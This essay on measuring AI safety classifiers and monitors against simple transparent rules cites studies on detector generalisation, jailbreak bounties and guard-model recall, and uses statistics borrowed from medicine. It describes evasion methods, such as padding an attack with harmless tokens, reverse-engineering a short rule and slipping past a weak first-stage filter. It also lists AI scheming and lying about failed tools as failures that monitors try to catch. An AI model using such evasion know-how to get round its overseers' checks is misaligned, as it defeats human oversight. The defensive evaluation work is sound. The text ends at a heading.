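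Ready-made learned detectors don't always perform better than simpler ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compared one such detector, LLM Guard, with models the researchers trained themselves, some based on word counts. LLM Guard did worse than the strongest of the researchers' models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. On one difficult set, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

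### Leaving one dataset out

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling all their examples and holding some back. Every source then contributes to both the training data and the test data, so the test says little about texts from a new source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied a stricter method, leave-one-dataset-out testing, to probes that detect malicious prompts. It works as follows:

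1. Collect texts from many sources. Fomin used 18 datasets with 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that were nearly alike.
2. Set one dataset aside and train the classifier on the other 16.
3. Use that classifier to score the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, which takes 17 classifiers.
5. Pool all the scores to compute one AUC, and also report the accuracy on each dataset.

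A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with ordinary shuffling but 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC fell by 0.08 for a probe on Gemma-3-27B and by 0.15 and 0.165 for probes on two Qwen models. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, because those scores may not be on quite the same scale.

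The gap exists mainly because a classifier can learn where a text came from instead of whether it is dangerous. Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier could label their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A classifier that Fomin trained to name the source of each text was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

One of the harmless datasets consists of business emails from Enron, and two of the malicious ones include emails with hidden instructions. A probe trained on some of the Enron emails wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the others. When Fomin left Enron out of the training data, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails, probably because most of the emails it had seen were attacks.

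Fomin also looked for features that owed their weight to a single dataset. If w is a feature's weight after training on everything, and w₋ᵢ its weight when dataset i is left out, then

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all the datasets

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.15. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Removing these 14 hardly changed the results, because other features carried similar information. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

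A developer could easily calculate retention for a word-count classifier, and a reviewer could then see which words had mattered in only one source. Fomin did not test word counts, but they would probably have lost more than the probes, since sources differ in vocabulary at least as obviously as in anything else.

Even when Fomin compared the probe and Llama Guard at the same 3% false positive rate, which one caught more depended on the kind of attack. The probe caught 60% of the instructions hidden in emails and other documents, and Llama Guard caught 27%. Of the direct harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to detect, the probe caught 64% and Llama Guard caught 97%.

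### Longer texts and new kinds of failure

A familiar attack can become hard to recognise inside a much longer text. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the simple probe that averages a score over every token missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed among large amounts of computer code. This can happen because harmless tokens lower the average. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any text with an average above 0. A prompt with 50 of each averages 1.5 and is flagged. If the attacker adds 10,000 harmless tokens, the average falls to −0.98 and the probe no longer flags it.

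A word-count classifier that adds up positive and negative weights has the same weakness. A probe that instead acted on the single most alarming token missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, because a long text has more chances to contain something alarming. A list of forbidden phrases would have this problem too. Google's preferred probe solved both problems with a more complicated design, which takes averages over short stretches of text and acts on the highest. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it had trained only on short texts.

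NEWS2 avoids the problem because every patient has the same few measurements. A points rule for an agent's commands could avoid it by scoring one command at a time, but it would then miss dangers that arise only from several commands together.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the kind of harm is new. Commercial guard models have trained on so much data that it is hard to find a failure missing from it. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD.

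They also tried adding a detector that measures how unusual a conversation is, whether or not it looks harmful. If each text had a single activation, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a text with an activation of 16 would be three standard deviations from normal. The *Mahalanobis distance* extends this to thousands of activations and allows for the correlations between them:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

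Here x is the list of activations for a new text, μ is the average over safe training texts, and Σ describes how the activations vary together. Feng and colleagues multiplied the distance by a constant and added it to the guard model's score. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Recall of the guard model | Recall with the distance added |
|---|---|---|
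| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The published average recall is 38.8% for the guard model alone and 44.8% with the distance added, but both averages include the familiar conversations. On the seven unfamiliar kinds, adding the distance raises recall from 31% to 38%, a useful gain from a short formula. A small guard model with the best added detector did at least as well as a model about 20 times its size without one.

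The drawback was that the combined system raised many false alarms on unusual but harmless inputs. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, while the combined system flagged 98.4%. After they gave the detector 20 Swahili examples, the share flagged dropped to 7.6% with no loss of recall. A developer would have to repeat this for every new kind of harmless input, which is feasible only if someone reviews what the system flags.

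The distance is easy to define, but it is not a transparent baseline because nobody can read the activations it uses. A readable substitute would need to do more than check length, because the researchers found that simple measures such as length and complexity could not easily pick out the unfamiliar conversations, though they did not try word counts.

### Patients and adversaries

Hospitals also encounter unfamiliar data, but few clinical scores are used on people who try to fool them. Patients benefit when NEWS2 detects that they are getting worse, and they have little ability to change their pulse to alter the score. Someone who wants dangerous information from an AI system has a strong reason to look for wording that the classifier gets wrong, and can rewrite a request as often as they like.

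A high average recall is therefore less reassuring than it would be in a hospital. If a classifier catches a share r of attempts, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − rⁿ

If a classifier has 95% recall, one attempt has a 5% chance of evading it, and 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of evading it at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker's ideas tend to resemble one another and a developer can ban an account after repeated flags. But an attacker who finds something that works can reuse it and tell others.

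Researchers who adapted their attacks to each target have got past many published defences, including twelve in a single study that Fomin cites. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can't reveal this weakness, because the people who built the held-out dataset weren't trying to beat the classifier under test. Finding it requires people or programs that attack the classifier itself.

### The best case for learned classifiers

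Anthropic has published some of the most extensive tests of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. They used language models to produce training examples from it, then fine-tuned versions of Claude to screen requests and answers. People can read the constitution, but it only states what the classifiers are supposed to do.

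The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

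A later version was practical to deploy. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of real traffic and adding 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The people in the bounty programme had not attacked this version, so the evidence of resistance to determined humans and the evidence of low refusals come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues compared it with strong baselines, though none was a fixed rule. The baselines were an unguarded model and three ways of prompting Claude to act as a classifier. The later version was more robust than all four, and it used less compute and refused less often than the prompted classifiers.

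The evidence on the successor system, from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, is closer to conclusive because people attacked the same design that Anthropic measured on real traffic. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Running cost, oldest system = 100 | Traffic refused |
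|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and certain, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the newest system were as weak as the oldest, attackers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The third system also shows the risk of relying on any one group of attackers. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

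Learned classifiers, like simple rules, can now run with little extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the last layer of the main model, which added roughly 4% more computation, worked slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25%. The 4% is illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. These results weaken the argument for simple rules that anything else takes too much computation. But the attackers whose prompts the researchers used had been trying to beat other classifiers, so these monitors might do worse against people who target them directly.

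The successor study also has evidence on whether different kinds of classifier miss different attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's. Equal weights were close to the best, as Dawes might have predicted. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. They did not test a written rule in place of the probe.

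Google's results are less encouraging. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks to disguise them, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them and Google's preferred probe missed 42%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Would a fixed rule do better?

A rule based on wording would probably do much worse than these classifiers. MoJE caught almost nothing in the new collections, even though nobody had written those attacks to evade it. Keeping a very short rule secret would not protect it for long. The invented score for agents has three yes-or-no items, which allow only eight combinations. An attacker who can see which commands are blocked could work out the whole rule in a few attempts.

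A rule that restricts actions is more likely to hold up against attackers who adapt, because they may have to give up part of what they want to get around it. If an agent can send data only to ten approved addresses, rewording a request won't let it send a stolen file anywhere else. An attacker's text also can't change a fixed rule, though it might lead a language model that reads it to allow an exception. However, the rule blocks every legitimate address that nobody has added to the list, and it doesn't prevent harmful answers in a conversation, where the text itself is the harm.

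A transparent rule is much safer as an extra layer than as a filter in front of a better classifier. Suppose a rule catches 60% of harmful requests, a guard model catches 95%, and their errors are independent. If the system blocks whatever either one flags, it catches 98%. If the guard model checks only the requests the rule flags, as it would if the rule were a first stage meant to save compute, the system catches only 57%, and an attacker who evades the rule also bypasses the guard model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the same warning about weak first stages in general.

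All of this is reasoning rather than measurement. Yang's tests of written rules on disguised commands did not involve attackers who were trying to beat those rules. Neither of Anthropic's bounty studies gave its attackers a points rule or a word-count classifier to beat, and Google's tests on disguised attacks didn't include either baseline. So these studies don't show how much better a guard model does than a transparent baseline when people are trying to defeat both. Testing this need not be expensive. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in bounties over their whole programme, and some of the same attackers could have spent a few days on a written rule guarding the same model.

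## How to measure the margin over a baseline

Whether the test cases come from paid attackers or from ordinary traffic, someone has to turn the results into a margin, and a careless calculation can reverse the verdict. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone sees a result, write down the baseline, the required margin and how many false alarms are worth accepting for each harmful request caught.
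2. Divide the labelled cases into training, validation and test sets, and keep near-copies of the same attack in the same set.
3. Build both methods from the same training set, with the same effort.
4. Set both thresholds on the validation set, so that each method flags the same share of harmless requests.
5. Run both methods once on the test set and record which harmful requests each one catches.
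6. Calculate the difference in recall, its uncertainty and the net benefit.
7. Repeat the calculation for each language, kind of harm and source of data, and for the two methods combined.

### Giving the baseline a fair chance

The learned classifier and the baseline should be trained on the same labelled examples, because the examples can matter more than the type of model. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected responses from seven language models and used another model to label the ones that complied with a malicious request. Llama Guard's F1 on their test set was 0.250 before fine-tuning and 0.807 after fine-tuning on about 30,000 of the labelled responses. A word-count classifier trained on the same responses might easily beat the original Llama Guard and lose to the fine-tuned one. A similar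 difference in training data probably explains why word counts beat ShieldGemma by a wide margin.

The developer doesn't need to give the baseline and the guard model equal computing power or general knowledge. A guard model has already learned a lot about language before it sees any labelled examples, and it will still have that advantage once deployed.

Equal effort is harder to arrange than equal data. Mishra and colleagues tried six ways of handling the rarity of harmful cases for every classifier, and used the validation data to choose among them. Whoever writes a points rule should also be able to read the training examples, draft several versions and keep the one that does best on the validation data. It helps if different people build the two methods, since the team behind a new classifier has little reason to spend weeks improving the baseline.

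A points rule may be unable to match the agreed rate exactly. Suppose it flags 0.4% of harmless requests at 3 points and 1.6% at 2 points, and the agreed rate is 0.5%. The simplest solution is to leave the rule at 3 points and set the classifier's threshold so that it also flags 0.4%. Edelson and colleagues similarly matched the recall of five hospital warning tools to that of NEWS.

The developer should fix all these choices in advance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends publishing the plan before the study, and sharing code and data where possible, to prevent "performance hacking".

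### A million requests

Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer has agreed to a false positive rate of 0.5%. Each method may then flag up to 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests.

| | Written rule | Learned classifier | Blocking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 600 | 750 | 0 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Recall | 60% | 75% | 0% |
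| Precision | 10.7% | 13.1% | none flagged |
| Accuracy | 99.46% | 99.48% | 99.90% |

The classifier catches 150 more harmful requests than the rule for the same number of false alarms, so its recall is 15 percentage points higher. Its accuracy is 0.015 percentage points higher than the rule's, and blocking nothing is more accurate than either. Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, so when harm is rare, false alarms largely determine the score.

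F1 is also a poor guide. The classifier's F1 is 0.22 when harmful requests count as the positive cases and 0.997 when harmless ones do, although its decisions are the same. Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 performance measures for two properties, and F1 was the only one that had neither. The first property is that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best score on average. The second is that the measure either describes statistical performance alone or properly weighs the consequences of errors.

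The AUC fails for a different reason. This developer can only use thresholds that flag at most 0.5% of harmless requests, which cover the first two-hundredth of the curve. A 15-point lead in recall across that whole range adds only 0.15 × 0.005 = 0.00075 to the AUC. Another classifier could gain far more AUC by ranking requests better at thresholds nobody would use, such as those that block a fifth of harmless requests.

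Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUC isn't misleading when events are rare, since its meaning doesn't change with the base rate. They are right, but they also say that no AUC value shows that a model is useful.

The published guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), also rejects the usual substitute, the area under the precision-recall curve, which Mishra and colleagues preferred because only 3.6% of their cases were harmful. That measure ignores harmless requests that the classifier correctly lets through, and it changes with the base rate. The guidance recommends reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC) with a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

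### Net benefit

Equal false positive rates make two methods easy to compare, but they don't show whether 4,995 false alarms is a reasonable price for what either method catches. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a limit on one kind of error by itself, because a tolerable limit depends on the other kind of error and on how common the event is. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that takes account of all three:

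net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of cases examined, and p the lowest risk at which one would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain p with a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's p is 10%, which means the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The fraction p/(1 − p) is then 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

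*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives p from the benefit of acting on a true case, P, and the loss from acting on a false one, L. Acting is worthwhile when risk × P is greater than (1 − risk) × L. The two sides are equal when the risk is L/(L + P), which is the value of p.

If the developer would block a request at a 1% risk of harm, 99 false alarms cancel out one catch. The rule's 4,995 false alarms then cancel about 50 of its 600 catches, which leaves a net benefit of about 550 catches per million requests. The next table gives the net benefit for other values of p.

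| p | False alarms that cancel one catch | Rule, net catches per million | Classifier, net catches per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 550 | 700 |
| 10% | 9 | 45 | 195 |
| 12% | 7.3 | −81 | 69 |
| 20% | 4 | −649 | −499 |

At p = 1%, the classifier catches 150 more per million than the rule. The gain is the same at every other p because both methods raise equally many false alarms. People who disagree about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss can therefore agree on which method is better, though they may disagree about whether to use either. A method does better than blocking nothing only if its precision is higher than p. At p = 12%, the classifier is worth using but the rule does more harm than good, and at p = 20% the developer should use neither.

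Net benefit is most useful when the false positive rates differ. Suppose lowering the threshold of the same classifier increases the harmful requests it catches from 750 to 850 and its false alarms from 4,995 to 14,985. Each extra catch comes with about 100 extra false alarms. At p = 1% the developer would accept 99 per extra catch, so the two thresholds are almost equally good. At p = 0.5% the lower threshold is better, and at p = 5% it is much worse.

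Comparing a model with the simplest alternatives can also show that an impressive result is only a small improvement. Van Calster and colleagues apply the formula to ADNEX, a model that helps surgeons choose between more and less extensive operations for ovarian tumours. At p = 10%, it flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours among 894 patients, a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every patient the more extensive operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43. For most safety classifiers, the obvious alternative is to block nothing, and developers should report that comparison too.

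The developer can't use p as the classifier's threshold unless the scores are accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but might persuade a patient with a 40% risk of cancer to refuse a biopsy. Guard models often overstate risk instead, because their training sets contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does. If a model learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and is otherwise well calibrated, a score of 50% means a risk of 0.1% in the example. To block at a true risk of 1%, the developer would need a threshold of about 91%.

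### Skill scores

Weather forecasters have a similar difficulty with rare events. In a desert, anyone who forecasts a dry day every day will nearly always be right, so forecasters measure improvement over a reference forecast that takes no expertise, such as the average for the time of year:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

With recall as the score and the written rule as the reference, the classifier's skill is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, so it reduces misses by 37.5%, from 400 to 250. The same 15-point lead over a rule with 80% recall would give a skill of 0.75, because skill measures the fraction of the rule's misses that the classifier eliminates. Skill can also make a trivial gain look large. Raising recall from 99% to 99.5% gives a skill of 0.5 but catches only five more requests per million. A developer should therefore report skill alongside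 the number of extra catches.

Forecasters often use this formula with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Suppose each method gives flagged requests a probability equal to its precision, and unflagged requests a probability equal to the share of them that are harmful. Compared with a constant forecast of 0.1%, the rule has a Brier skill of 0.06 and the classifier 0.10. Both scores are low because most flagged requests are harmless, but either method could be well worth using at p = 1%. Van Calster and colleagues consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same data, but its values have no intuitive meaning and it doesn't weight false alarms and missed harmful requests by how serious each is.

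### How precise the margin is

A different set of test requests would have given a slightly different margin. Because both methods judge the same requests, the uncertainty depends mainly on the harmful requests that only one of them catches. Let b be the number that only the classifier catches and c the number that only the rule catches, with n now counting only the harmful requests in the test. Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the standard formulas:

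margin = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the margin. The table shows this interval for two tests of different sizes. In both tests, the rule catches 60% and the classifier catches 75%.

| Harmful requests (n) | Only the classifier catches (b) | Only the rule catches (c) | Margin in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
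| 2,000 | 450 | 150 | 15 ± 2.3 | 12.7 to 17.3 |
| 200 | 45 | 15 | 15 ± 7.3 | 7.7 to 22.3 |

If the required margin is 10 points and the whole interval has to lie above it, only the larger test passes. The smaller test still leaves almost no doubt that the classifier is better. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, divides b − c by √(b + c), which gives 3.9 for the smaller test, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 10,000 tests. But it checks only whether the two methods differ, so a developer who has to show a 10-point lead needs the interval. For small samples, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours the mid-p version over the traditional exact test, which is too cautious.

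Testing both methods on the same requests also saves work. If the developer had tested each method on its own 2,000 harmful requests, the margin would have been uncertain by 2.9 points instead of 2.3, even though the test would have used twice as many requests. Even when both methods share requests, a developer needs about 430 harmful ones to have an even chance of showing that a true margin of 15 points exceeds 10, and about 1,170 to have a 90% chance. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to use at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome to assess a single model.

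Erdoğan and Gülhan's example shows how uncertain a measured difference can be when there are few positive cases. They compared two skin tests for allergies and found that one detected more cases than the other. For nickel, with 122 allergic patients, the difference was 16 points, with an interval from 9 to 24. For lanolin, with eight patients, the difference was 12.5 points, which amounts to one patient, and the interval ran from −10 to 35.

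The simple formula is unreliable with so few cases. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, recommend correcting the interval by adding 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to n. The correction hardly affects the test with 200 harmful requests, where the margin becomes 14.9 ± 7.4, but it widens the interval for lanolin to between −23 and 43 points.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but collections of attacks often contain many variants of a few templates. In the extreme case, where each method catches either all the variants of a template or none, 2,000 attacks from 50 templates amount to only 50 independent cases, and the uncertainty is about 15 points instead of 2.3. A developer can avoid this false precision by counting templates instead of requests.

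### Margins from drug trials

Drug regulators use these intervals to decide whether one treatment is better than another, or close enough. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the EU's medicines regulator, describes the two main standards. A new drug is superior if the whole 95% interval for its advantage lies above zero. It is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −Δ, where Δ is the largest acceptable loss, set by the researchers beforehand. Requiring a 10-point lead is stricter than either standard.

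| Standard | Where the whole interval must lie | Test with 200 harmful requests (7.7 to 22.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, allowing a 5-point loss | Above −5 | Passes |
| Superiority | Above 0 | Passes |
| Superiority by 10 points | Above 10 | Fails |

A non-inferiority test would suit a classifier with some other advantage, such as covering more languages or needing less upkeep. But a classifier can pass this test and still be clearly worse than the baseline rule. If the interval for its advantage runs from −4 to −1 points, it passes with a 5-point allowance even though the rule catches more.

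The choice of Δ therefore matters a great deal. The US drug regulator's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016) distinguishes two margins. M1 is the entire effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. A new drug that falls short of the existing one by less than M1 has some effect, but perhaps very little. M2 is smaller and preserves as much of the existing drug's benefit as clinicians think important. In the worked example, a method that flagged 0.5% of requests at random would catch 0.5% of the harmful ones, so M1 would be 59.5 points. A classifier with 10% recall could be non-inferior by that standard. That recall is far too low for a replacement, so safety classifiers need something like M2.

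EFSPI (2025), a federation of European drug-industry statisticians, called the decision on M2 "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood" in its comments on a 2010 draft of that guidance. It wanted regulators to require only M1 as proof that a drug works. The complaint about subjectivity is fair, but M1 is an easier test because meeting it shows only that the new treatment is better than nothing.

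Non-inferiority tests have another weakness, which also affects claims that a classifier and a rule are tied. A badly run trial tends to make two drugs look alike. EMA warns that this raises the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority, but not of wrongly finding superiority. Easy safety benchmarks likewise make a classifier and a rule look alike. EMA's preferred remedy, where it is ethical, is a three-armed trial with a placebo. A developer could similarly include a method already known to be much worse or much better than the rule. If the benchmark doesn't show a difference between that method and the rule, a tie between the rule and the classifier is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

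Some statisticians think requiring significance at all is a mistake. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in a second paper titled *Decision curve analysis*, argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain the difference. They describe an invented study of 600 men in which a model for prostate cancer spares nine men in 100 a biopsy, after allowing for the cancers it misses. At p = 10%, the result narrowly fails a significance test. At p = 5%, even a study of 250,000 patients would probably fail one. Doctors who waited for significance would go on doing unnecessary biopsies. Vickers and colleagues would use the model now and consider the uncertainty when deciding whether to pay for more research.

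For the smaller test above, they would advise deploying the classifier and then collecting more cases, since the best estimate of 15 points exceeds the required 10. This is sensible if the developer has only two options and delay leaves users exposed. It is riskier if the developer tried 30 classifiers and submitted the one with the best result, because the best of 30 results is usually partly due to luck. The stricter standard and a fresh test set each protect against some of that luck.

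### Errors in the false alarms and the labels

The paired formula covers only harmful requests and assumes that the threshold achieves the agreed false positive rate. A threshold that flags 0.5% of 2,000 harmless validation requests flags only ten, so its true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.9%. With 100,000 requests, the range narrows to between 0.46% and 0.54%. Collecting that many is fairly easy because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, and people need to check only the few hundred requests that a method flags.

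Suppose the rule actually flags 0.4% of harmless requests and the classifier flags 0.6%. The classifier then raises 1,998 more false alarms per million requests. At p = 1%, these false alarms offset only 20 of its 150 extra catches, but at p = 10% they offset 222, so the rule is better. Developers should therefore calculate net benefit from the false positive rates in the test data, not the rate they aimed for.

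The bootstrap is one way to include this uncertainty, and Van Calster and colleagues used it for most of their intervals. The developer draws a new sample from the existing cases, allowing repeats, then sets both thresholds again and recalculates the margin. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the margins give the interval. Ash and Hughes-Oliver offer a formula for a related problem, in which each threshold is set to select a fixed share of the test cases. In simulations where only 0.2% of cases were positive, their formula detected real differences more often than the standard paired methods did.

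Wrong labels can distort the margin more than chance does. If labellers mistakenly mark just 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, the test set in our example gains 999 false "harmful" cases, almost as many as the real ones. Both methods correctly let nearly all of these through, but the test counts them as misses. The rule's measured recall falls to 30% and the classifier's to 38%, so the margin shrinks from 15 points to 7.5.

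Such errors are likely because people disagree about harm. Two people labelled 1,050 responses for Mishra and colleagues, and one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. They agreed on 93% of all the responses, but most of those were easy harmless cases. They agreed on only 93 of the 171 responses that at least one of them called harmful. A developer could calculate the margin under each person's labels and see whether the verdict changes.

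Random labeling errors usually shrink the margin, but errors that the labels share with the guard model can inflate it. If a language model labels the test and the guard model is built from a similar one, both may misjudge the same requests, and the guard model's errors will be scored as correct. The most efficient check is to have people relabel the cases on which the guard model and the baseline disagree, without seeing either result. In the larger test, those are 600 of the 2,000 harmful cases, plus the requests labeled harmless that only one method flagged. People should also relabel a sample of the remaining cases, since both methods can make the same mistake.

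### Languages, groups and sources

In the following breakdown the rule works better outside English, although the overall result is the same as before.

| Harmful requests | Number | Rule's recall | Classifier's recall | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,600 | 65% | 85% | +20 |
| Other languages | 400 | 40% | 35% | −5 |
| All | 2,000 | 60% | 75% | +15 |

False alarms need the same breakdown. If 80% of harmless requests are in English, an overall rate of 0.5% could average 0.3% for English and 1.3% for everything else, so people writing in other languages would be wrongly blocked more than four times as often.

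Results for small groups are imprecise. If the two methods disagree on 30% of the 400 requests in other languages, the margin there is −5 ± 5 points, which is consistent with anything from a tie to a 10-point loss. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 languages and two equally good methods, there is about a 40% chance that the rule will look significantly better in at least one. A practical standard would require the classifier to beat the rule overall and be non-inferior in each large group, and would treat poor results in small groups as a reason to collect more cases.

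The same caution applies to sources of data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing gives a margin for each unfamiliar source. The lowest margin serves as a warning, because attackers will look for whatever the classifier handles worst. But the lowest of many noisy results is too pessimistic. If the true margin were 15 points on all of 17 datasets, each with 100 harmful requests, the lowest measured margin would average about 6 points. Vickers and colleagues mention a method from medicine that combines results from several hospitals to estimate the probability that a model would have the highest net benefit at a new hospital. A developer could do the same with datasets and report that probability beside the worst result.

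### Adding the classifier to the rule

The paired test also gives the catch rate for the two methods combined. In the larger test, both methods caught 1,050 of the 2,000 harmful requests, only the classifier caught 450, and only the rule caught 150. A system that blocks whatever either one flags would therefore catch 1,650, or 82.5%. At that rate, it would catch 825 harmful requests in the million. False alarms would double to 9,990 if the two methods never flagged the same harmless request.

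| Starting point | Addition | Extra catches | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch | Worthwhile if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Classifier | 225 | 4,995 | 22 | 4.3% |
| Classifier | Rule | 75 | 4,995 | 67 | 1.5% |

At p = 1% the developer should use both the rule and the classifier. At p = 3% it should replace the rule with the classifier, because adding the classifier is worthwhile but the rule is then no longer worth keeping. Using both would be more attractive if some of their false alarms overlapped, and might be if the developer adjusted the two thresholds together on the validation data.

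### Who should set the margin

All these calculations need a value of p, so someone has to estimate what each kind of error costs. If wrongly blocking a request costs a user $1 in lost time, and an average harmful request that gets through does $99 of damage, p is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The $99 average has to include requests from the many people who would never act on the answer or could have found it elsewhere. The average damage varies enormously with the kind of harm. For insults it might be $4, which would make p 20%, too high for either method in the example to be worth using. For help with a biological weapon, p could be a tiny fraction of 1%.

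A developer knows the most about the harm from false alarms, since it can see how often blocked users give up or complain. It can't judge misses well by itself, because most of the damage falls on people who aren't its customers. Specialists in each kind of harm should estimate the damage from misses, and someone who isn't responsible for the classifier's success should make the final choice. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range for p of 5% to 40%. A range is often enough, because nobody has to settle on an exact value if the classifier has a higher net benefit than the rule across the whole range. Vickers and colleagues stress that researchers should agree on the range before seeing the results, and that people commonly misunderstand the results as a way to choose the best p.

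The required margin should come from costs that net benefit leaves out. Vickers and colleagues allow researchers to subtract the burden of using a test from its net benefit, and evaluators can subtract a classifier's running costs in the same way. Suppose the classifier costs $2,000 more than the rule per million requests, and catching a harmful request is worth $99. To pay for itself, the classifier has to catch about 20 more harmful requests per million than the rule does. That is 2 points of recall if 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, but 20 points if only 100 are, so it is better to set the margin in harmful requests caught per million than in points of recall.

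A developer that demands 10 points in the original example is therefore requiring an extra 8 points to make up for losing a rule that people can read. It would keep the rule even if the classifier could stop up to 80 more harmful requests per million after accounting for its own costs. That requirement might be reasonable when the system decides who loses an account and people need to contest the decision. It would be much harder to justify when the system screens for requests for help with weapons.

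## How a requirement could be written, met and evaded

A well-chosen margin has no effect unless a law, a customer or a company's own policy makes developers measure it. American and European officials have written several rules about automated decisions that could serve as models, but none of the four described here requires developers to compare a learned classifier with a simple rule. One American memorandum came close to requiring this, but the government has since withdrawn it.

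### Alternatives, existing processes and readable reasons

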